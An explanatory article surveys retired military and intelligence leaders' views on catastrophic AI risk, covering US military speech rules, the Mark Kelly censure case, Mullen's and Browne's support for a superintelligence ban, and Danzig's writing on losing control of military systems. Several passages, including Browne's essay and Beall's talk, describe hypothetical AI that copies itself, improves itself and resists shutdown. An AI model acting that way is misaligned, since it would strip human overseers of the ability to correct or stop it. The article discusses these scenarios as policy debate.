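# Retired military and intelligence leaders on catastrophic AI risk

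## What serving and retired officers may say, and why AI catastrophe was hard to raise

Retired military and intelligence leaders differ on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some have warned of it in public or signed appeals such as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Others see different dangers in AI, or oppose any ban, pause or deliberate slowdown. It matters who takes which position because, in theory, officers who would dismiss a professor will listen to an admiral. "Leaders" here means former flag officers (generals and admirals, of any service and country), former defence ministers and service secretaries, and former heads of intelligence agencies.

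The theory concerns people still in uniform, and it would have to explain cases like the following. Suppose a lieutenant colonel on a planning staff has to brief a general on the risks of the next ten years. She has slides on drones, cyber attack and the supply of computer chips, and would like to add one on the chance that a company builds an AI system and then loses control of it. Nothing on the slide would be secret or insubordinate, but she has to guess how her audience will react. The general might ask a good question, or he might ask which film she got the idea from, and people would remember that at her next briefing.

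Her slide is about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Discussion of it usually focuses on systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Her fear of the smile is what people call the giggle factor, the expectation that raising a subject will draw laughter and damage the speaker's standing. An admiral's name at the foot of the slide might give her cover, meaning the protection from professional ridicule that comes from being able to cite a respected person who said the same.

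This kind of cover depends on retired people being free to speak and serving people being free to repeat what they say. This section examines how free each group is.

### Limits on serving officers

The best-known limit on an American officer's speech is Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code that Congress wrote for the armed forces. The article, published in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, allows a court-martial to punish any commissioned officer who uses "contemptuous words" about Congress, the President or Vice President, or the secretaries in charge of defence, the individual services and homeland security. It also covers the governor and legislature of any state where the officer is on duty or present. The article doesn't forbid any subject, so an officer could speak about human extinction without breaking it, as long as the speech didn't use contemptuous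 words about these people or institutions.

The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Article 88*, a commentary from the Air Force Reserve, distinguishes criticism from personal contempt. Prosecutors may not charge an officer for adverse criticism of an official in a political discussion, however emphatic, if it is not personally contemptuous. Nor should they ordinarily charge an opinion expressed in a purely private conversation, though comments on social media rarely count as private. Whether the statement is true makes no difference. The commentary cites a Lieutenant Howe, whose conviction a court upheld because he had publicly shown contempt for his commander in chief, not because of his political views.

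So the lieutenant colonel could tell a conference that superintelligence might kill everyone. She could probably add that the government is doing too little about it. But calling the Secretary of Defense a fool for ignoring the problem would get her in trouble, even if she were right.

The leading case outside Article 88 is *Parker v. Levy* (1974). Captain Howard Levy, an Army physician, had publicly urged soldiers to disobey orders to deploy during the Vietnam War, and a court-martial sent him to prison. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court upheld the sentence because a force that depends on obedience may restrict speech in ways the Constitution would not otherwise allow. A warning about a technology differs from Levy's speech because it does not urge disobedience, unless the speaker also tells troops not to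 use the technology.

The Pentagon's Directive 1344.10 also limits partisan political activity. Officers on active duty may vote and hold opinions, but they may not campaign for a candidate or speak at a partisan rally. AI risk is not in itself a partisan subject, but it could become one if a party adopted it. An officer who spoke about it would then face the concern about politicisation that researchers have studied in experiments with military messengers.

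None of these rules applies to a slide in an internal briefing, so if the lieutenant colonel leaves it out, the law is not the reason. The rules constrain officers more in public, though more by requiring care than by prohibiting speech. An officer with a career ahead of her therefore has strong reason to leave public argument to people who have retired.

### What follows an officer into retirement

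Under a law passed by Congress, retired members of the regular U.S. forces who draw retired pay remain subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Judge Richard Leon discusses this provision in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). These retirees still have a duty to obey orders, and the services may recall them to active duty. Article 88 applies to "any commissioned officer" and makes no exception for retired ones, so in theory a retired general who insults the President could face a court-martial.

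Recall to active duty is mostly theoretical for retirees. In Protect Democracy's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026), 72 former service secretaries and retired senior officers cite a 2016 Pentagon instruction that treats retirees as a source of last-resort manpower, or of skills the services cannot find elsewhere. They know of no retiree who has ever been recalled in the way the government has recently suggested.

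Still, it is odd that military law continues to apply to the people whose word is supposed to count for most. An admiral who served for thirty-five years is still subject to the code, while a lieutenant who resigned after four can say what he likes. About 2 million people are military retirees in this sense, and some 17 million other veterans left the forces and have no further connection with them, according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised 'disobedience' to service members*.

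The Uniform Code does not bind former civilian leaders, such as defence secretaries and intelligence chiefs, unless they also draw an officer's pension. Staff of the Central Intelligence Agency, however, sign a lifelong secrecy agreement that requires them to submit what they write about intelligence for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced that agreement against a former officer who had published a book without submitting it. The reviewers look for classified information, which an opinion on superintelligence drawn from public sources would not contain. But a former director who wanted to argue from what he had read in office would have to clear the text first, and might have to cut the most persuasive part.

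British rules draw roughly the same distinctions but restrict retired officers less. Serving personnel need permission to speak publicly on defence matters. Retired officers generally fall outside service law unless the forces recall them. Section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 bars former members of the security and intelligence services for life from disclosing what they learned there.

### The attempt to punish Mark Kelly

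Until recently, a retired American admiral writing an opinion piece could treat his continued membership of the armed forces as a formality. The case of Senator Mark Kelly has made that assumption less safe. Kelly, a former combat pilot and astronaut, retired from the Navy as a captain in 2011 and won a Senate seat for Arizona as a Democrat in 2020. A captain ranks just below the admirals and draws his pension under the same law, so what the courts decide about Kelly bears on them too.

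On 18 November 2025 Kelly appeared in a video with five other Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services. The Trump administration had sent National Guard troops into American cities and begun lethal strikes on boats that it said were smuggling drugs. Kelly introduced himself as a former Navy captain and told people in uniform, "You can refuse illegal orders." Six days later the Department of Defense announced a review of his conduct and said it might recall him for a court-martial.

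Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth formally censured Kelly by letter on 5 January 2026. He accused Kelly of a sustained pattern of statements, from June to December, that described lawful operations as illegal and counselled troops to refuse orders. He also reopened the question of Kelly's retirement rank, which could have cut his pension, and warned him that further such statements might bring criminal prosecution. Kelly could send a written rebuttal but had no right of appeal. On the same day, the Navy gave him ten working days to respond to proceedings over his rank. The censure letter was the only factual basis for those proceedings.

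Kelly sued a week later. In mid-February, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict him and the other five lawmakers. Two days later, Judge Leon barred Hegseth from enforcing the censure or continuing the proceedings over Kelly's rank, as Rizzo reported in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*.

Leon's reasoning matters more to other retirees than the result does. The government rested its defence of the censure entirely on *Parker v. Levy*. The district court found that the cases in that line all involved people on active duty or speech on military bases, and that no court had extended them to retirees. Government lawyers found one retired officer punished for his words, an Army captain arrested in the 1890s after sending an offensive letter to a general. But the captain had complained only about the manner of his arrest and confinement, and the judges in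 his case never discussed free speech. Leon reasoned that an active-duty soldier who urges others to ignore orders can directly weaken a commander's authority, while a retiree lives among civilians and does not threaten discipline in the same way by speaking. Congress had placed retirees under the Uniform Code, but Leon answered that Congress cannot narrow the First Amendment by statute.

The government appealed on 24 February, and three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 7 May. John Bailey, for the Justice Department, argued that retired officers remain part of the armed forces, can be called back, and can influence service members, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly*. The belief that retired officers have this influence also makes them attractive as messengers on AI, but Bailey used it as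 a reason to restrain them. Neither side presented it as a research finding, and a lawyer's assertion is poor evidence that the influence exists.

Bailey told the court that retirees who wanted to speak freely could resign their commissions, giving up the benefits of membership along with its obligations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. Judge Florence Pan was openly incredulous that people should have to surrender what they had earned in order to repeat a rule that the service academies teach. Judge Cornelia Pillard pointed out that Kelly, unlike Levy, had never urged anyone to disobey a lawful order. Pan also said there might be a separate standard for retirees, somewhere between those for active-duty service members and civilians, which nobody had worked out because the government had never argued for it, the Arizona Daily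 Star reported in *Pentagon*.

RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reports that the injunction was still in force and the appeal still pending in mid-September 2026. RadarOnline is a gossip site, but the article draws on the court file.

For a retired admiral who wants to warn about AI, most of this is reassuring. He would not be advising anyone to disobey. Hegseth took his two grounds of censure from Articles 133 and 134 of the code, which punish conduct unbecoming an officer and conduct prejudicial to good order and discipline. Military courts read both narrowly when the conduct is speech. The former secretaries and officers explain that under Article 134, prosecutors must show a "direct and palpable connection" between the words and harm to the military mission or environment. A warning about superintelligence seems unlikely to meet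 that test.

The ruling gives other retired officers only limited reassurance. Leon issued a preliminary injunction, so he found that Kelly was likely to win, but a final judgment may differ. He also said the government's argument was even weaker against a member of Congress, whose job includes overseeing the military. The appeals court could side with Kelly on that ground alone, or because he only restated settled law, and leave open what an ordinary retired general may say. The censure also went well beyond the video. Kelly's lawyer told the appeals court that it covered his criticism of military leaders for firing admirals and generals and surrounding themselves with "yes men", Reason reported. A retired admiral's warning that superintelligence is dangerous would be far from anything in that letter, but an accusation that the Pentagon's leaders are reckless about AI would be closer.

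Fear may also keep retired officers quiet. The 72 signatories told the appeals court that they knew of many fellow veterans who would join public debate but were staying silent for fear of official reprisal. This is weak evidence of how many are silent, because the signatories gave no names or count and were trying to win a case, but Leon accepted an earlier version of the claim as a sign that the deterrent was already working. The signatures, however, suggest that some veterans are still willing to speak. Leon counted 41 retired officers behind the brief in his court, and by April the appeal brief had 72 signatories. They include Michael Hayden, who ran both the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, and Gary Roughead, a former head of the Navy. Retired leaders this prominent seem willing to annoy a sitting Secretary of Defense over their right to speak, but that doesn't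 show whether a one-star general who lives on his pension would do so over AI.

### Mark Beall's account of Washington

The rules don't restrict internal briefings, yet catastrophic AI risk was still hard to raise in them. Mark Beall, a civilian who worked on AI at the Pentagon, gives one first-hand account of why. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) said that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might arrive soon, or discounted the possibility.

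He blamed this on the technologists, some of whom were sitting in front of him, rather than on laughter. Not long before, he told them, many people who worried about AGI had thought it dangerous to discuss it with Washington. They called it an "info hazard", meaning knowledge that does harm by spreading, because officials who grasped what AGI could do might rush to build it. On this account, the lieutenant colonel's general had never heard a serious person make the case because such people had decided not to discuss it with officials like him.

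Beall also described an obstacle largely separate from ignorance and ridicule. Members of Congress, officials of two administrations and people in industry kept telling him that it was too late and nothing could stop the race. Someone who believes that may take the danger seriously and still see no point in a slide about it.

The way he spoke in May 2025 shows traces of the giggle factor. He assured his listeners that a system which resists attempts to shut it down was not the plot of a Dan Simmons novel, and he addressed the *Terminator* films with a joke borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark, presumably because he expected the comparison. To guard against ridicule, he cited some of the country's best scientists and the heads of the leading American AI companies. He named no general, although he was a former Pentagon official.

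His evidence has plain weaknesses. The talk was a call to action that proposed a treaty with China and even nationalisation, so he had a motive to describe people as unaware of the danger. He spoke of Washington in general, Congress included, and described no particular briefing at which an officer raised the subject and regretted it. He also reported that people at war colleges and in military journals had begun to whisper about pre-emptive war over AGI, including strikes on data centres. So some officers were already discussing AGI in professional settings, but as a matter of rivalry between states, which soldiers know how to brief. Loss of control involves no enemy, which may be part of why it is harder to brief.

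How much a retired leader could help the lieutenant colonel depends on which of these obstacles she faces. If her general would laugh at the concern, she can point to an admiral's signature on a warning. If he has never heard of the problem, someone needs to explain it to him, and a scientist might do that as well as a retired leader or better. If he thinks the race cannot be stopped, a famous name on a warning will not persuade him unless the warning includes something he could order his staff to do.

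## Retired leaders who call for superintelligence to be halted

Admiral Mike Mullen was the highest-ranking officer in the American forces as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence. He does not seem to have said publicly why he signed. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also signed it and has argued for a ban at length.

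### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched the thirty-word statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold. Developers must have "broad scientific consensus" behind the view that they will build it safely and keep it under control, and they must also have "strong public buy-in". The text appears in the Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026).

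The thirty-word statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how anyone would measure the public's consent. Fortune (2025) reported that in a poll the Institute released alongside the statement, 64% of American adults wanted no superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present unregulated development. A sponsor's poll on an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence of what people would accept later. Still, the requirement for public consent matters, because without that consent the ban would stay in place even if every expert were satisfied. A military reader would also notice that neither condition mentions what a rival country is doing.

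The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. The preamble, which CBS News quoted, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that a developer would reach sooner. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. His description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", although the blogger thezvi offered a reading that partly does so in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks the signatories want to forbid any step with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence under present conditions, but don't want to stop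 ordinary AI. People who think superintelligence is many years away should therefore expect the ban to change little for many years.

The preamble also states that the organisers wanted the list of names to "create common knowledge" that more and more specialists and well-known people opposed rushing to build superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Ten officers on a planning staff might each worry about losing control of AI and assume that the other nine would laugh. They could speak up without new evidence about AI, but they would need to know that the others worry too. A public list with an admiral on it could help if all ten have seen it and know that their colleagues have.

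Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that people would not be happy to sign it if it spelled out how the ban would work. Stopping everyone from building superintelligence requires global coordination, and as thezvi understood him, Ball feared that this meant a world body with almost unchecked power. He also objected to the conditions for lifting the ban, because researchers would have to show that superintelligence is safe, and he could not see how they could continue their existing work under a prohibition. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply asked that nobody ever build superintelligence.

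The writer Scott Alexander replied that a vague declaration of values is useful because it establishes that people care, and specific plans can follow. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, pointed out that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, correctly, that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. The difference matters more to soldiers than to most readers, because a general who hears of a ban will want to know who inspects the data centres and what happens when a country refuses. The statement's defenders can fairly reply that its thirty words were never meant to answer these questions, but an officer who presents it at a briefing will still have no plan to show.

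### Mullen's signature

The organisers featured Mullen's name prominently. He was one of ten people thezvi found at the top of the statement's front page, along with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Obama's National Security Advisor, Susan Rice. Fortune's launch-day report paired Mullen with Bannon to show how diverse the signatories were. Hardin named him as the example of a national security figure.

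None of them quoted Mullen. Hardin's announcement quotes two actors, two evangelical leaders, a former president of Ireland and Prince Harry (twice), but not Mullen. There appears to be no later interview or article in which Mullen explains why he signed.

Mullen's signature is reasonable evidence that he wants superintelligence prohibited for now, but it does not show that he thinks AI could kill everyone, and he has not said so. The thirty-word statement gives no reasons for the ban. Its preamble lists several worries, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security risks and "even potential human extinction", and a person could sign because of any of them.

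This may not matter to listeners who defer to Mullen's rank instead of judging the question themselves. A sceptical general would probably ask what Mullen's reasoning was. He might add that Mullen retired in 2011, before the present wave of AI began, and that nothing public shows how closely he has studied it since.

### Mullen's earlier warning about debt

Mullen had spoken out on an unexpected subject before. While chairman he described the national debt as a threat to national security, and he stood by this in retirement, telling Colvin (2012) in *Adm. Mike Mullen* that it was "the single biggest threat to our national security". He reasoned that others would keep losing confidence in the country unless it got its debt under control. Over four decades in uniform he had found that the world expected the United States to lead, and it worried him that anyone now questioned this.

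In the same interview, Mullen named only Russia's nuclear weapons and cyber attack as threats to the country's existence. He thought the nuclear weapons were well under control, with a chance of use as close to zero as it could be, while a cyber attack could shut down transport and banking. He called debt the biggest threat because it slowly weakened the position from which America dealt with everything else. That distinction is clear only from the full interview. There is no such interview about superintelligence, so nobody can tell whether he considers it a threat to the country's existence or a gradual drain on its strength, like the debt.

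His remarks on cyber attack come closest to an argument about AI. He said that leaders could no longer delegate the subject to part of their organisation, because they decide on investment and policy and so have to understand it themselves. He has not publicly connected these remarks to his 2025 signature.

Politicians who wanted smaller deficits quoted the chairman's debt warning for years, but it did not change the budget, and the debt has more than doubled since 2012. The episode is a poor test of whether he can make a subject respectable, because complaining about government borrowing already was. A critic could also cite it as a sign that he was already prone to calling things outside his field the greatest danger.

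In Colvin's view, Mullen's Senate testimony that it was right to end the ban on openly gay service members played a large role in ending it. But Mullen was then a serving chairman testifying about forces he helped to lead, and the lawmakers he addressed would decide the matter. He now holds no office and has no special authority on superintelligence.

### Wolfsthal and Beall

Two former national security officials added comments to their signatures, but neither had held one of the posts counted here. Nor had Rice, who ran a White House staff rather than a department.

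Jon Wolfsthal was a special assistant to the President and a senior director at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He called AGI a common challenge for humanity and objected to casting the debate "as a struggle between so called doomers and optimists". He put the burden of proof on developers and their funders. He wrote that the technology, which could be smarter and faster than humanity and just as lethal, "must not be unleashed" until they know it cannot escape human control.

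His comment differs slightly from the statement he signed. He wrote about AGI, which falls short of superintelligence, so his warning covers weaker systems. "Unleashed" also suggests release into the world, so a reader could agree with his comment and still let a company build such a system without releasing it, which the statement would prohibit.

Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who described how little Washington knew about AGI, wrote that when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build doomsday bunkers, "prudence demands we listen". He had also cited the bunkers in his 2025 talk, but they are weak evidence because rich people prepare for all sorts of disasters. More usefully, he distinguished between two races in that talk. He accepted that America is competing with China for economic and military supremacy, and thought strategists understood this. He called the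 race towards superintelligence "alien to our strategic thinking".

The distinction between military AI and superintelligence would help an officer who does not want to sound opposed to military AI. She could favour better drones and faster intelligence analysis and still want to stop superintelligence. But the same companies, chips and models may serve both purposes, so a government that wanted to lead in military AI and halt the race to superintelligence would have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

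### Des Browne's case for a ban

Browne ran the Ministry of Defence from 2006 to 2008, when British troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. He sat in the House of Commons from 1997 to 2010 and then in the House of Lords until early 2026, according to the biography in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement by the EASLG*. He was vice chair of the Initiative, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear danger, for twelve years.

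In late 2025 Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith helped lead a campaign by ControlAI, a group that lobbies against superintelligence (City AM, *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). They argued that superintelligent AI could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons", and more than 100 British parliamentarians joined them. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number above 125 by July 2026, with Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leading the campaign.

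Those politicians did not all endorse a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asks the government for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had already promised such regulation, so an MP could sign without going far beyond government policy. The number of signatories also reflects hard lobbying by ControlAI, which has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians since November 2024, as well as the Prime Minister's office.

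Browne himself goes further, and set out his full argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* in June 2026, before that summer's AI incidents. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank whose work British officers might read, published the essay and noted that the views were his alone.

He begins with his time as defence secretary, when he believed that nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity and had seen secret information about the destruction it would bring. He now thinks that superintelligence poses a threat "analogous in scale to that of nuclear war". Few AI researchers have the nuclear experience to make that comparison. Soldiers can also grasp it easily, because armed forces already plan for nuclear war without embarrassment.

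Browne notes that in the years before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He argues that today's leading AI scientists have made no such finding. They say there is no technical way in sight to control systems more intelligent than people.

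The comparison joins two different kinds of claim. The physicists of 1945 could calculate whether a specific reaction would run away. The AI scientists report that they lack a method of control, which is alarming but does not provide a probability of disaster. Browne could answer that this makes caution more urgent, since nobody would have allowed the test if the calculation had been impossible.

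He next argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear bomb, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. A state that built one would in effect be giving up control to the system itself. He adds that even with bombs under human command, the world has needed statecraft and luck to survive eighty years, and that the same luck may not hold with something nobody commands. This is probably his argument that best fits military training, because officers spend their careers worrying about who controls a weapon and whether the order to stop will get through.

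He wants the British government to prohibit the development of superintelligence on British soil and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He does not think the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, can protect the country, because companies submit to its evaluations voluntarily. A British ban would affect at least one major developer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the other leading companies are in America and China.

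On Ball's problem of how to make other countries comply, Browne argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This holds only if governments agree that the technology cannot be controlled. A government that expected to control its own system would see a great advantage in having one first, and Browne offers no scheme for inspecting such a government or dealing with it if it cheated. His proposal still gives an officer more to work with than the thirty-word statement Browne signed, because a military staff could at least study how a coalition might verify a ban.

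Browne's word offers officers only limited cover, for two reasons. The biography in RUSI's *Lord Des Browne* lists him as an adviser at ControlAI, so he is not independent of the group whose conclusion he shares. And on whether superintelligence would escape control, he openly relies on scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, arguing that political leaders have a duty to listen when the people building a technology call it a threat to humanity. He adds his own judgement, as someone who once had political charge of Britain's nuclear forces, that the danger they describe belongs in the same class as nuclear war.

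### Retired leaders on five lists

Browne writes that he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, along with Hinton, Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures. Mullen also signed, so the October 2025 list includes at least two retired leaders. It is one of five public appeals since 2023 that such leaders might have signed.

| Appeal | What it asks for | Signatures | Retired leaders |
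|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 | Not established |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk of extinction from AI | Hundreds | Not established |
| Call for AI red lines, September 2025 | International limits on unacceptable AI risks | Over 300 prominent figures | Not established |
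| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions hold | 134,015 by June 2026 | At least two: Mullen and Browne |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including the same ban | Several hundred individuals by May 2026 | None |

Former presidents and prime ministers signed some of these appeals, and former defence ministers may well have too, so "not established" does not mean zero.

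The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter of March 2023, which Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. The organisers cited human cloning and the modification of inherited genes as examples of research that society had already restrained. No pause followed. thezvi thinks the letter did lasting harm, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who suggests that future AI might be dangerous. If he is right, an appeal can make the risk easier to ridicule, and retired military leaders have reason to read one carefully before signing.

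The extinction statement came two months later and proposed no pause or law. It is a single sentence stating that reducing the "risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was at the top of the list of signatories, although he had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that organised the statement, wanted to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge that many experts took the worst risks seriously. The signatories included Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal. A retired leader's signature on this statement would be more useful in one respect to an officer afraid of ridicule than Mullen's on the later one, because it would commit the signer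 to the view that extinction is a real possibility.

The call for AI red lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer who had joined the call said that more than 300 prominent figures backed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The peer also said it sought a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. That wording is so close to the October statement that the peer may have confused the two.

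The October statement gained signatures quickly. Fortune counted more than 1,000 at launch, and the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 later the same day. The total passed 50,000 soon afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute reported 134,015 by June 2026. Almost all the signatories are members of the public. The total may interest a politician, but an officer worried about her standing will care more about how many signatories she recognises from her own profession.

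Some press reports also listed Mullen as an endorser of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, but he is not on the declaration's own list. The declaration is easy to confuse with the October statement. The same institute backed both, and Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the October demand almost word for word. The Institute's announcement of the October statement names Mullen, and its website now dates that announcement to 27 March 2026. When the declaration came out on 4 March, Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, named Bannon, Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as endorsers, but not Mullen.

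The endorsers listed in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) by May 2026 included no retired military or intelligence leader, though one man gave his job as chief of an IT management division in the U.S. Army. A retired officer who supported the October statement might have hesitated over the declaration because it covers much more, including children's use of chatbots, criminal penalties for some company executives, and legal personhood for AI. Under one clause, nobody should design AI systems able to control weapons of mass destruction.

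## Retired leaders who warn of other AI dangers or oppose a halt

Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, predicted in 2018 that the American military would lose control of some of what it builds. He took the competition between armed forces as given and asked how to limit its accidents, without asking the military to stop building. Robert Dees, a retired Army general, worries more that America will fight with AI that belongs to somebody else. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who brought AI into the Pentagon, is most cautious about using AI with nuclear weapons.

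### Danzig on accidents in an arms competition

Danzig made his case in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. The report covers synthetic biology and autonomous systems as well as AI, and Danzig addressed it to people who work in national security.

Danzig starts from most officers' belief that technological superiority is worth having because it deters attack. But deterrence only works on an enemy who is deciding whether to attack. It cannot prevent a software fault or an unintended interaction between two systems. The new technologies are complex and opaque, and they affect one another, so he thinks a reasonable person should expect accidents and sabotage. Rivals soon copy each invention, and many will care less about safety than the United States does and spend less on it. As more countries field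 more of these systems, there are more ways for something to go wrong. The pursuit of superiority therefore tends to increase the risk of losing control, even when it succeeds.

Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate this risk, and he sees no way to eliminate it or even keep it from growing. An officer competing for time in a briefing therefore has a harder case to make, because she cannot give a figure for the risk.

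Defence officials usually answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person makes the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thinks this helps little and will help less over time. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with him, explains that a ship's captain rarely sees the enemy ship. Radar, satellites and drones feed data to computers, which combine it into a picture on a screen. The captain can refuse to fire but has no independent way to check the picture.

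The article adds some cases that appear to be the reporter's own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile. The operator did not override the decision to fire in time, and both crew members of the jet died. The Army then took its Patriots off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned it back on, and an American pilot died. These cases are easier to raise with a general than superintelligence is, because they require no speculation about future machines.

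Danzig's example of a system escaping its operators' control is the outbreak of the First World War. By 1914 the great powers had tied railways, telegraphs and mass armies into detailed timetables, and each feared that the other side would be ready first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Historians still argue about whether they were right, but Danzig's argument requires only that the people running the plan believed they could not change it.

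Danzig takes the protections around nuclear weapons as his model, but he thinks nuclear weapons were the easier problem. A bomb cannot copy itself or rewrite the code that controls it, and people do not rely on it to decide whether to use it. Des Browne drew a similar contrast in 2026 to argue for a ban on superintelligence. Danzig concluded instead that engineers should design safeguards in from the start, because adding them once everyone depends on the technology is very expensive and perhaps impossible.

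A military staff could begin several of his other proposals on its own authority. He wants planners to spend less time on enemy attacks and more on accidents. He wants designers to build systems that fail safely and recover quickly, with off switches where possible, and to let outsiders try to break them. His report also reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny used before launching a new programme when he was director of IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Its questions include how long a rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether America would regret having developed it if someone stole it.

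The most demanding proposal is to cooperate with opponents such as China and Russia on reporting accidents, sharing controls and eventually agreeing on treaties. Danzig told Breaking Defense that nuclear arms control had been laborious and imperfect but had made the world safer. He said nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while many experts in the 1960s expected dozens.

Danzig and Browne both write about losing control, but they mean different things by it. Danzig expects it to happen "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways", and much of his advice is about what to do afterwards, which assumes that people can still recover. If a superintelligent system permanently escaped human control, recovery plans would be useless, and only treaties and safeguards built in beforehand could have helped. Danzig treats a hostile military AI as an extreme case and considers ordinary error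 far more likely. His 2018 writing does not settle whether to support a ban.

### What Danzig said in 2025

By July 2025 Danzig sounded more impatient. He said the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI, but needed "to get out of bed". He had written a paper about AI and cyber security, and in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* he explained that AI can automate both repairing software and attacking it. Whoever first gets a more capable model therefore has a large but short-lived advantage. They can fix their own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant weaknesses in an opponent's.

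He also described himself as "skeptical about the concept of AGI and even superintelligence". He said AI improves quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, so he expected no single moment when AGI would arrive. He thought even a very capable system would have to work through existing institutions rather than sweep everything away. He also had a practical objection, that expecting AGI to change everything gives people an excuse to do nothing until it comes.

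He seems sceptical about how superintelligence would arrive, but not about how powerful it would be. In the same interview he said he could not imagine a future in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or similar companies held a superintelligence privately. Even leaving aside its military uses, he said, they could use it to sway politics or disorient financial markets. Governments make sure that no private citizen has an army they cannot control, and he thought the same principle should apply to superintelligence. He admitted that he had no satisfying answer to the question of who would then control the government.

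His advice in 2025 is hard to reconcile with his warning in 2018, because planting weaknesses in a rival's software creates more of the hidden interactions that he had said would cause accidents. He was aware of the danger, and said that if an AI-driven cyber attack hit America, he would not know whether a machine had malfunctioned, something had escaped by accident, like a virus from a laboratory, or an enemy had attacked. In 2018 he had accepted that the military would pursue superiority despite such risks, and he still accepted this in 2025.

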